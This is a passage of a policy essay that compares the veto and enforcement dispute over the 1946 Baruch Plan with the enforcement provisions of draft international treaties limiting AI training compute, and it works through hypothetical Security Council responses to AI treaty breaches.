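Acheson thought that no sanction against a great power could be automatic, because there was no international sheriff to impose it. He told Ross in November 1946 that the violator Americans had in mind was the Soviet Union. If it broke the treaty, he believed, the world would split at once into Soviet and American blocs of roughly equal strength, and war would follow. A voting rule would not change this, so he dismissed discussion of enforcement as "paper talk". He accepted that the treaty needed an enforcement system but did not want to rely on it heavily. He said Baruch's emphasis on it had led the United States into an "insoluble problem".

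Other critics considered the clause unnecessary. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a state violated the treaty, a veto in the Council could not stop the other signatories from responding as they saw fit, even by declaring war. This argument is weaker today because the Charter's limits on the use of force carry more weight, but it still holds for measures such as ending exports.

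In April 1946, Baruch's associate John Hancock heard Oppenheimer predict that Americans would act quickly against a violator. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946) records that he was not convinced. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war and nobody had stopped them, and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

Acheson was probably right about a Soviet violation, but he was wrong to dismiss small powers as "not our problem". The nuclear cases that later reached the Council concerned North Korea, Iran and Syria. Punishing them did not require war with a great power, but Russia and China could still block it. Baruch's clause would have been most useful in cases like these, which hardly anyone was discussing in 1946.

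### The Soviet counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan to ban atomic weapons first and work out control afterwards.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | Given up at the end of a series of stages | Disposed of once control and penalties are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
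| Punishment | Not specified | Penalties fixed in the treaty | Left to each state's own laws |
| Veto | Not addressed | Removed in atomic matters | Kept |

The Soviet Union objected first to the order of the steps. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the transition. Baruch also wanted the international authority to survey the world's uranium early. Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. The United States could then abandon the process after conceding very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

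Inspection was also dangerous for the Soviet Union, because inspectors would learn where its atomic plants were and an enemy could then bomb them. This fear had some basis, since several American generals argued in these years for attacking before the Soviet Union could build a bomb.

The Soviet Union also expected to lose most votes. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, wrote that any international control body would probably be American in reality. Without a veto, a majority friendly to the United States could have found the Soviet Union in violation and ordered its punishment. The United States had little reason to fear that majority, so the veto would have mattered much less to it.

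The Soviet plan was just as one-sided. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months. The Soviet Union, which had started a crash programme to build its own in August 1945, would have kept its plants and promised to punish its own violations. Acheson observed that one could hardly expect states to police themselves.

The two sides moved closer on inspection, at least on paper. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Joseph Stalin's files. In October 1946, Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but these would belong to the "Security Council system". The cables do not show that Stalin wanted an agreement, and he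 may only have wanted a better answer to American criticism.

### Ten votes to none

In early November 1946, Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on, and said he had definite information that Britain disagreed with Baruch. But on 30 December, the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Gromyko objected again that removing the veto violated the Charter. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result a tribute to the plan's fairness. The Soviet government must have seen it more as proof that it would lose any vote on enforcement.

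During the drafting, Mexico had proposed a clearer rule than Baruch's. Under its amendment, which the United Nations (1946) reprinted with the report, the Council's unanimity rule would "have no relation to the work of the authority". This wording dealt with the authority's own duties, such as inspection, so a state could accept it and still keep its veto over sanctions. That would have been a much smaller concession than Baruch wanted.

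The Council could not agree on the report and sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Commission produced a second report that September and admitted in a third, in May 1948, that it had reached a stalemate. On 22 June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed an American draft resolution to approve the Commission's proposals. The General Assembly pressed for more talks, but the negotiators suspended them in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

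### Did the veto clause sink the plan?

The best evidence against the no-veto clause is the attention it received. Delegates criticised it from the first day, and Gromyko was still objecting to it on the day of the vote. The clause let him defend the Charter instead of explaining why his government would not open its plants to inspection. Baruch had also told the American public so often that the clause was essential that he could not easily drop it. On this view, a plan without the clause might at least have kept the negotiations on inspection, where the Soviet position was moving.

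Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. Stalin was already building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials wanted to keep their bombs as a defence against the large Soviet army. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and by mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Some historians are harsher about Baruch himself. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy".

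Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. His memory alone would be weak evidence, but the crash programme and a Soviet directive of November 1948 support it. Under the directive, the Soviet delegation was to call a proposed system of production quotas useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The old dispute over the order of steps had therefore continued even though the quota proposal had nothing to do with the veto. Oppenheimer had reached a similar conclusion before Baruch spoke. In April 1946, he called his own plan "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet system, and recommended making an honourable offer to find out whether the Soviet Union would cooperate.

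The case that the plan would have failed anyway is therefore stronger, though not conclusive. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they had much less research to draw on about the Soviet side than about the American one. Even so, the clause made the Soviet refusal weaker evidence about whether the Soviet Union would accept inspection, which the United States had meant to test.

### How far the parallel with AI holds

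The order of steps would cause similar trouble in an AI agreement. If the United States were ahead and the first stage were a survey of every large data centre and its chips, China would have to reveal how much computing power it has before the United States accepted any limit. Negotiators could reduce this problem by having both governments disclose at the same time and applying the limit to both from the first day.

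A country can also overestimate its lead. Most American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for many years, and the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised them. In January 1946, military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. A government that believed it was years ahead in AI would likewise see little reason to bargain.

AI inspections could also expose secrets that a rival would want. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear technology, and they note that control is easiest where dangerous and productive uses are clearly separate. AI chips serve both uses, so an agreement that relied on a chip feature to block only the forbidden one would be a gamble much like denaturing, unless engineers had already shown that the feature worked.

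The problem of the hostile majority has changed more. Of the two great powers in 1946, only the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted. Today, China would probably be outvoted in an agency dominated by the countries that supply advanced chips, while the United States could be outvoted in one where every state had a vote, as it was in the General Assembly over Nicaragua. Because either could be outvoted, both might insist on a veto, but they might also agree on a rule that protects each of them, such as requiring votes from several regions for a finding.

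Having two leading states instead of one monopolist could also make agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power would have made a balanced bargain easier to find in 1946. They also point out that agreement on AI is harder in one respect, because a state that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, but nobody knows of a comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

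*Cold War to Code War*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI, draws the lesson that states resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. This is true, but it does not help negotiators decide how much to ask for. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The IAEA, founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch proposed, supports this view, although its record in Iran and North Korea shows the limits of those powers.

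The largest difference from 1946 is that companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments controlled atomic energy. Acheson rejected a comparison between atomic energy and the opium trade because opium smugglers were individuals, whom states could punish, while the violators of an atomic treaty would be states. A company that secretly exceeded a training limit would be closer to the smuggler. Its government could stop the training run and prosecute the managers without a Council vote. The veto would become a problem only if that government had approved the run or decided to protect the company.

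## What draft AI agreements put in place of the Council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published two draft treaties in late 2025. The September draft would let a majority of fifteen governments find a state in breach, with no vetoes. The November draft would require both the United States and China to agree to a finding, so either could block one against itself. Both drafts would let a single state use force without anyone else's approval. Other proposals leave punishment to the Security Council or to the few states that supply AI chips.

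### Reporting to the Council

One option is to leave punishment to the Security Council, as the IAEA does. The treaty proposed in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations. Its Article II would require states to report to the Council "any instances in which an individual or group is suspected" of developing highly dangerous AI.

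The draft treaty requires only suspicion, so a government could complain based on its own evidence, as Russia did under the Biological Weapons Convention. At first, no inspectors could check that evidence, because the draft only commits states to negotiate about creating an agency. The phrase "individual or group" also describes a rogue company better than a government's own project.

Miotti's clause does not specify what the Council should do with a report, and the treaty's articles on enforcement and disputes provide no alternative after a veto. Under Article XII, states in a dispute "shall consult together" and seek a peaceful settlement. If China vetoed a draft resolution about a Chinese training run, the other parties would be left with consultation.

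*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) warns that AI governance needs some way to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves like this. But its AI counterpart to referral is a funding agency that makes grants conditional on compliance. The threat of losing a grant might discipline a university laboratory, but the United States and China do not depend on grants.

### Fifteen governments and no veto

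MIRI's September text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require governments to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared data centres, where a new agency would monitor them.

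The agency's Executive Council resembles the Security Council in its membership. Five of its fifteen seats belong to the permanent members, and all the parties elect the other ten for two-year terms. But each member has one vote, and none has a veto. A majority can approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) and can also determine that a state has broken the treaty.

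Eight elected members could therefore order an inspection of an American data centre even if all five permanent members objected. The five could not prevent the vote by walking out, because the quorum is two-thirds and the ten elected members would meet it exactly.

After finding a violation, the council could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, "call for sanctions" or recommend the use of force. Unlike the Security Council, it could not oblige other governments to apply the sanctions. A majority could condemn the United States, but each government would decide for itself whether to stop trading with it.

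The accused state would also keep some ways to obstruct. It must let inspectors in within 24 hours, but the members of the inspection team need its approval, so it could stall by rejecting names. The agency is supposed to work with governments on lists of approved inspectors, which would help if they agreed on the names before a dispute began. Every party can also veto amendments to the main text, so it would be very hard to fix a voting rule that worked badly.

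Under the draft, disclosing evidence of a violation is harder to block than imposing penalties. If the agency determines that a declared training run violates the treaty, it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. The clause does not require a vote, so a council majority friendly to the violator could not suppress the evidence.

The permanent members may refuse to join. The United States would have one vote in fifteen on whether foreign inspectors could enter its data centres, including military ones. It accepted similar terms in the OPCW, but chemical weapons mattered much less to American power than AI does.

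### Two governments and two vetoes

By November, MIRI had abandoned majority voting. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) kept the limit of 10^24 operations but gave the Executive Council only two initial members, the United States and China. They argue that decision-making power should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities" and that the agreement will be easier to adapt if few governments have to consent to each change.

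Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the council. The draft does not define the word, but MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes a council that governs by unanimous consensus. No clause stops the accused from voting. A finding that the United States had broken the agreement would therefore need American consent, and so would a challenge inspection on American soil. Each of the two governments can also veto any decision by the agreement's technical body, presumably including an order to pause a dangerous training run.

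Scher and colleagues compare their proposed council to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The comparison is misleading because neither Russia nor China could stop the Board from reporting Iran in September 2026. The proposed council could expand, and every new member would get a veto. If Britain, France and Russia joined, it would have the same five veto holders as the Security Council but no elected members.

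In one respect, however, the two vetoes make the agreement stricter. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations may start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, have approved it in writing. Under the September draft, a run could go ahead if the agency had not responded within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. Negotiators who cannot get rid of a veto can still make it far more useful by applying it to dangerous activity instead of to the punishment for that activity.

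The technical body must also share all its information, unfiltered, with both governments, so the United States could block a finding but could not keep the inspectors' evidence from China. Other parties have no right to the same access and would depend heavily on what the two governments chose to share.

The dispute procedure is fast by diplomatic standards but slow compared with a training run. If China complained about an American run, the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. A data centre running 100,000 H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed would pass the limit on training compute in about seven hours.

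The draft therefore relies much more on physical controls than on rulings. Large clusters would already be under inspection, and a facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify how it was using its chips. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites, equal to 16 H100s, would need about five years to reach the limit.

If the two members reached a deadlock, one of them could leave. The United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. Under the AI agreement, a withdrawing state must give a year's notice, and during that year the council and the technical body can take steps to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. But a departing council member would presumably keep its veto until it left, and could use it to block those steps.

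### The claim of self-defence

Article XII of both drafts lets parties act despite any deadlock. If there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits, any party may take "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

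Except in emergencies, a state should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A veto there would not stop the state from going further. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues add that the council in their draft could pass its recommendations to the General Assembly and the Security Council, as the OPCW can. Neither draft makes the use of force depend on the Security Council's response.

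The condition about superintelligence is easier to meet than it looks, because Article II automatically counts any unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained an ordinary commercial model slightly above 10^24 operations would therefore meet it. Only the requirements of necessity and proportion would then protect its data centre from attack, and the attacking government would judge first whether they were met.

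The drafters rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence, and argue that superintelligence could arrive so quickly that states must act pre-emptively. The claim is weak under existing law. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force, and Article 51 makes an exception "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state can strike first when an attack is imminent, but a training run is not an attack, and the developer may not intend to harm anyone. MIRI mainly fears that developers will lose control of their systems.

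The Security Council has rejected a similar argument. In June 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor and said it was defending itself against future nuclear weapons. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in resolution 487.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that the Charter permits it. Scher and colleagues also cite the Security Council's powers under Chapter VII, but a state acting alone does not have those powers.

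Parties would promise not to treat measured protective actions as aggression and not to retaliate. That promise might have some legal effect, because a state can consent to foreign force on its own territory, though lawyers disagree about whether it can consent years in advance. The promise cannot bind countries that never joined, but Article XII covers them too.

The Executive Council would review each action only afterwards. The September draft would allow a majority to find that an American strike had been disproportionate, but the November draft would allow the United States to block that finding.

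Trade measures are much easier to justify legally, because states are normally free to stop selling chips. Hacking a data centre to spy on it is not a use of force, but destroying its equipment with malicious code probably is. Seizing another country's chips by force certainly would be.

Timing makes the legal problem worse. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no government could prove that it had deleted every copy. Under Article XII, protective actions end once the activity stops or the owner gives up the chips, but neither condition accounts for copies of a finished model. A strike would have to come before the training run ended, when nobody could yet know how dangerous the model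 would be.

### Could fear replace enforcement?

Some researchers think an agreement on superintelligence would need little enforcement. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and well informed. On those assumptions, they argue, a race could provoke a war or end in a loss of control over the AI. Each government would therefore prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, and would break the agreement only if it feared the other side was breaking it.

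Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 4, a race between both sides at 2, and holding back while the other side races at 0. It should keep the agreement if it thinks the other side is more than 25 percent likely to do the same. If mutual restraint is worth only 5, the figure rises to 67 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Katzke and Futerman believe that imperfect inspections could be enough, since each side needs less certainty about the other when a race is more dangerous.

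The result changes if racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, say 11 against 10. The government then does better by racing whatever the other side does, and it needs a penalty to hold it back. A government might value racing alone more if it thought it could control superintelligence, or if it wanted a slightly better commercial model and did not expect a training run just above the limit to endanger anyone. Inspectors would probably find such small violations first. Katzke and Futerman's argument is more persuasive for an open attempt to build superintelligence, where the other side's reaction would be most frightening.

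### Coalitions of suppliers and middle powers

States that supply chips can act together without a voting rule, because each government decides on its own export licences. The supply chain has so few companies that the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off much of the supply to a state that broke an agreement. None of them would have a formal veto, but each could weaken the measure by continuing to sell.

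The September draft would turn this leverage into a standing rule. The agency would normally refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a state outside the treaty, so a state that withdrew would lose its supplies without a vote. But if a state broke the rules and stayed in the treaty, the agency would normally approve its chip purchases until the council decided otherwise. The agency would assess the risk of diversion or withdrawal before allowing a sale of chipmaking equipment.

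Taiwan complicates this plan because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement, like Taiwan's existing agreement with the IAEA and the United States, under which it accepts IAEA inspections. China would have a veto over the body that made this arrangement, so it could demand concessions on Taiwan's status in return for its approval.

Export controls also work only on new chips. Barnett thinks governments could manage a few uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. If those states already had enough untracked chips for a large training run, tracking the rest would no longer be enough. He thinks weak enforcement can be reversed, but that the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. A coalition would therefore have to act before a suspected state had stockpiled chips.

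A different plan, set out in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, is for middle powers to found an agreement without the superpowers. Its members would deter any state, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Without such an agreement, a middle power that cannot win the race to superintelligence or stop it alone could only ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respected its sovereignty. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager".

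Neither superpower could veto the decisions of a coalition it did not belong to, but the United States could pressure members one at a time. The coalition could impose heavy penalties on members that left, though these would also make governments more reluctant to join. The plan seems feasible only if several major suppliers feared superintelligence more than losing American support.

One objection to all these coalitions is that a few governments would decide for everyone else. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 percent, and that only 39 countries host public cloud regions. Under the November draft, these two countries, which have the most to protect, would decide what all the others could train. They could also bomb a data centre in a country that had never agreed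 to the rules.

Scher and colleagues reply that a halt has to cover every country because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that the United States and China have the influence to bring the others in. They would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the council could invite other governments to its discussions. These points explain fairly well why the two countries have to take part, but they give a third country little reason to trust their judgement in a dispute, especially when either could block a finding against itself and the third country could not.

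The objection also has practical consequences. Gomes, who is writing about open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than limits on training, argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. Countries that resent a training limit could do the same, leaving a coalition with more violations to punish and less help in finding them. Gomes favours a multilateral institution with a role similar to the IAEA's, along with hardware safeguards.

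### Penalties built into the chips

Hardware could also enforce a limit without waiting for a political decision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine export controls and chip tracking with restrictions inside the chips. A chip could be limited to a set number of operations, or need a licence to keep working. A large cluster could shut down automatically if it passed a threshold.

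A licence that expires would work rather like the snapback clause for Iran. If the United States and China both had to renew the licences every month, either could stop the other's chips by refusing, without having to win a vote. But each could also shut down a large part of the other's economy over a false accusation or an unrelated quarrel. Neither government is likely to accept that risk for chips in its hospitals, banks or armed forces, but either might accept it for a separate group of chips reserved for large training runs.

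The technology is also unproven, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that require hardware changes. A government with the chips on its own territory can also spend years trying to disable the controls, so inspectors would still have to check them.

### Where each design leaves the veto

The table compares who would decide on consequences for a breach and what would happen without any further decision. The row on supplier states assumes that each government already requires a licence for chip exports.

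| Design | Who decides | Votes needed | Who can block | What follows automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Security Council | Nine of fifteen, with no permanent member against | Any permanent member | Nothing after the report |
| MIRI, September 2025 | Council of fifteen governments | A majority | No single government | Chips that inspectors cannot verify must be switched off |
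| MIRI, November 2025 | The United States and China at first | Consensus | Either government | Facilities that inspectors cannot verify must shut down |
| Protective actions in both MIRI drafts | Any party | None | Nobody beforehand | Other parties must not retaliate if the action meets the conditions |
| Supplier states | Each exporting government | None | No one formally, but each supplier can keep selling | No sale without a licence |
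| Licensed chips | Whoever issues the licences | Depends on the agreement | Any government that controls the chips and can bypass the lock | Chips stop when the licence expires |

Only the September draft removes the veto from findings of non-compliance, but a great power could still avoid being bound by it by not joining. The November draft gives the veto to two governments instead of five, which would make it easier to act against most countries, though not against the United States or China. Russia and France, for example, could not protect an ally. Article XII removes the veto over force by removing the collective decision, so a mistaken government could start a war before anyone else had checked its evidence.

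Barring the accused from voting would fix part of the November draft, but only if the council had more than two members. With two, China alone would decide cases about the United States, and vice versa. Neither would sign an agreement on those terms. The council would need several other members that both governments trusted to judge the evidence, perhaps with each government choosing some from outside its own alliances. If both governments abstained, the remaining members could order an inspection by majority vote. The United States and China could keep their vetoes over the use of force, where a wrong decision would be most dangerous.

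## Three AI breaches taken through the Council

Only two of the seven cases in the table led to Security Council sanctions. In the other five, a permanent member protected itself or another state.

| Accused, and subject | From finding to first Council sanctions | Who shielded it | What the veto or its threat stopped | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, nuclear | 15 months (September 2005 to December 2006) | Russia and China | The panel of experts, in 2026 | The sanctions, though Russia and China deny they are in force |
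| North Korea, nuclear | 13½ years (April 1993 to October 2006) | China, later with Russia | Lower oil limits in 2022, the panel of experts in 2024 | The sanctions, and monitoring by eleven governments |
| Syria, chemical weapons | None, after findings in 2016 and 2017 | Russia, once with China in 2017 | Sanctions and the joint investigators' mandate | Attribution by the OPCW, which also suspended Syria's vote |
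| Syria, reactor | None, after a finding in June 2011 | Russia and China | No draft reached a vote | The IAEA's finding |
| United States, Nicaragua | None, after a judgment in June 1986 | Itself | Two calls to obey the judgment | The judgment and an Assembly resolution |
| Russia, Ukraine | None | Itself | A demand to withdraw, in February 2022 | Assembly resolutions, a register of damage, national sanctions |
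| China, Korea | None | The Soviet Union | A call to withdraw, in November 1950 | An embargo that the Assembly recommended |

The General Assembly recommended a non-binding embargo on China three and a half months after finding that China had committed aggression, faster than the Council acted against Iran or North Korea.

Suppose that an agreement caps training runs at 10^25 operations and that all five permanent members have joined it. The agreement's agency discovers a run heading for 10^26, ten times the limit. What happens next depends mainly on who is responsible for the run. The vote counts below are guesses based on earlier votes.

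### A state without a patron

A state with few allies starts the run on 20,000 smuggled Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, the run would pass the limit in about two weeks and finish in about five months. In the second month, the agency notices that the state's electricity use does not match its declared chips, and the state refuses to admit inspectors. The agency's board finds the state in breach and refers the case to the Council.

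Iran in 2006 is the nearest precedent. The Council would probably first demand that the state stop the run and open the site. That resolution might pass by fourteen votes to none, with one abstention. If the state ignored it, a ban on selling it chips or renting it computing power might pass by thirteen to none, with Russia and an elected member abstaining. China and Russia would want concessions in return for not vetoing the ban, as Russia did when it had its reactor project at Bushehr exempted. China might ask to exempt the older chips that its companies export.

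If the Council acted as fast as it did after North Korea's first nuclear test, it could interrupt the training run. If it took fifteen months, as with Iran, the ban would come about a year after the run had finished. The ban could still make the next run harder, but its effect would be limited because the state had already smuggled its chips. It would mainly oblige transit countries to look for smuggled chips.

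The permanent members also got along better when they imposed sanctions on Iran than they do now, which makes the precedent less encouraging. Security Council Report counts ten vetoed drafts in the 1990s and seven in 2024 alone, the most in any year since 1986.

A state without a patron can also acquire one. North Korea became much more useful to Russia once it had ammunition to offer, and Russia ended the expert panel soon afterwards. A government with a powerful illegal model could offer a permanent member a copy, and it could offer more the longer the Council waited.

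If Russia or China did veto the ban, the few states that supply advanced chips could fall back on export controls. These would work better here than in the other two versions, since the accused makes no chips and no large supplier has a reason to protect it.

### A state that hosts other countries' data centres

Many states have AI data centres that foreign companies own, run or supply. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 132 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) equipped for AI in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had equipment for training models. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

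American companies operate 87 of these 132 hubs, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 of the hubs are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run ones are abroad. The NZ Herald reports that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

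The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest example of a host that depends on the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building a one-gigawatt cluster there for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, whose first 500 megawatts were due in 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the first Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026. Saudi Arabia has made similar arrangements. Chavez's *U.S. AI Statecraft* lists its AI company HUMAIN's deals with Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

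The UAE has needed American permission for its chips. Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE* reported that even Microsoft had to get a licence to send tens of thousands of them to its own operations there. In November 2025, the United States authorised 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for the country, and in July 2026 it lifted its ban on chip exports there, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, those 35,000 chips could pass the agreed limit in three or four days and reach ten times the limit in about a month.

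Suppose the illegal run takes place in Abu Dhabi, where an Emirati company rents the chips from an American operator. (The example is invented, and nothing suggests that the UAE plans such a run.) The American government could order the operator to switch off the machines and would hardly need the Council to stop the run, so the case would probably come to a vote only if the United States had decided to tolerate it. The United States would then have good reasons to veto a ban on chips for the UAE. A ban would hurt American companies and an important partner, and an investigation might find that the American operator had known about the run.

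The United States has often used its veto to protect another state. SCProcedure's *Against a draft resolution on Jerusalem, United States cast its 85th veto* counts 43 American vetoes on Middle East issues between 1972 and December 2017. The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council – Veto List* lists seven more by September 2025, not counting the April 2024 veto of Palestine's application for UN membership. Together these make up 50 of the 94 American vetoes. They did not all concern Israel, but Security Council Report says that protecting Israel's interests has been the most frequent reason for American vetoes for more than five decades.

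Since 2000, the United States has used its veto to protect Israel almost as often as Russia has used its own to protect Syria. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) counts 17 American vetoes of drafts on the Middle East and the Palestinian question in that period, though the UN library's list has 18. Russia vetoed 18 drafts on Syria, and China joined it on ten. In September 2025, the ten elected members proposed a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza and the release of all hostages. Fourteen members voted for it, but the United States cast its sixth veto over the war (Nichols, 2025). The United States has usually argued that such drafts are one-sided, much as Russia did over Syria.

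Israel is a close ally with strong support in American politics, which the UAE cannot match, so South Africa may be a better precedent. The states that protected it did so partly for commercial reasons. Security Council Report notes that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had strong economic ties with the apartheid government, and jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981. They often argued that punishment would be counterproductive. But on 4 November 1977, four days after they vetoed three drafts on South Africa, the Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on the country. A patron with commercial interests may give up some of them if protecting the accused becomes embarrassing enough. In the UAE case, the United States might accept a demand that the UAE delete the model but veto any limit on chip sales.

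A chip ban might get ten votes in favour, with the United States against and four abstentions. That is less support than the Gaza drafts received, because other members also rely on American cloud companies and might fear that the ban would set a precedent for their own data centres. If the sponsors expected a veto, they might never ask for a vote.

The fallback would be weak because an Assembly recommendation to stop selling chips to the UAE would be aimed mainly at the United States, which had just vetoed the same measure. Other suppliers could cut off equipment, but most of the chips are American designs. The agency could still publish its finding, and the UAE might decide that the run was not worth the damage to its reputation as a safe place for foreign investment.

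If the host relied on Chinese companies instead, China and Russia would probably both veto the ban. Their two joint vetoes earlier in 2026, on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in April and on the Iran panel in September, suggest a vote of eleven to two with two abstentions, which was the result both times according to the Greek site Dnews. The fallback would be stronger here because the United States and its partners would not need China's agreement to stop selling the host advanced chips, although China might supply its own.

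### The United States or China

If the United States were responsible for the breach, the precedent would be Nicaragua, which went to the Council with a judgment from the International Court of Justice. The agency would have a finding instead, and a Council member would propose that the United States stop the training run and admit inspectors. In 1986, a similarly mild request received eleven votes and was vetoed by the United States. A request about AI might receive only nine or ten, because governments would be reluctant to risk their access to American models and chips over a technical limit. A resolution needs nine votes to pass, so with eight it would fail even without a veto.

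If China were responsible, the vote would probably again be eleven to two with two abstentions, with Russia joining China's veto. China has shown more restraint than Russia, but each time it abstained while Russia vetoed alone, the resolution concerned another country, and China has never had to vote on sanctions against itself.

An accused government may sincerely want an investigation and still not get one. In July 1952, the Soviet Union vetoed an American proposal for an inquiry into charges that the United States had used germ warfare in Korea. The charges came from Soviet allies, who could then keep making them. The UN library lists a second Soviet veto on the same question six days later. If China accused the United States of a secret training run, either government might have a reason to block a Council investigation. An innocent government therefore needs inspections that no Council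 vote can stop.

The Assembly's debate on the Iran panel on 1 October 2026 suggests that its response to a veto may have limited effect. According to Global Issues, the procedure ends when the Assembly's president sends the Council a summary of the discussion. The president, Khalilur Rahman, told members that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action".

An emergency special session could go further. A recommendation to stop selling advanced chips to China might pass by 85 votes to 30, with some 60 abstentions. That would meet the two-thirds requirement, and the Assembly's 1951 recommendation would be the precedent. The main suppliers would already have strong reasons to follow the recommendation. A call for the United States to comply might pass by a larger margin, as one did over Nicaragua, but few suppliers would be willing to apply an embargo against it.

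The other leading AI state would therefore decide most of what followed. It could suspend the whole agreement, which would punish the violator but also end the limit for everyone. It could also claim the right to one training run of the same size and keep the rest of the agreement in force. That response would be proportionate, and knowing about it in advance might deter a government that wanted to get ahead. But if the limit exists because large models are dangerous, a matching run would create a second dangerous model. A better response would target the violator's advantage, for instance by demanding that the violator lock away its model under inspection. The other state would then do a matching run only if the violator refused.

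### How far AI could advance during the delay

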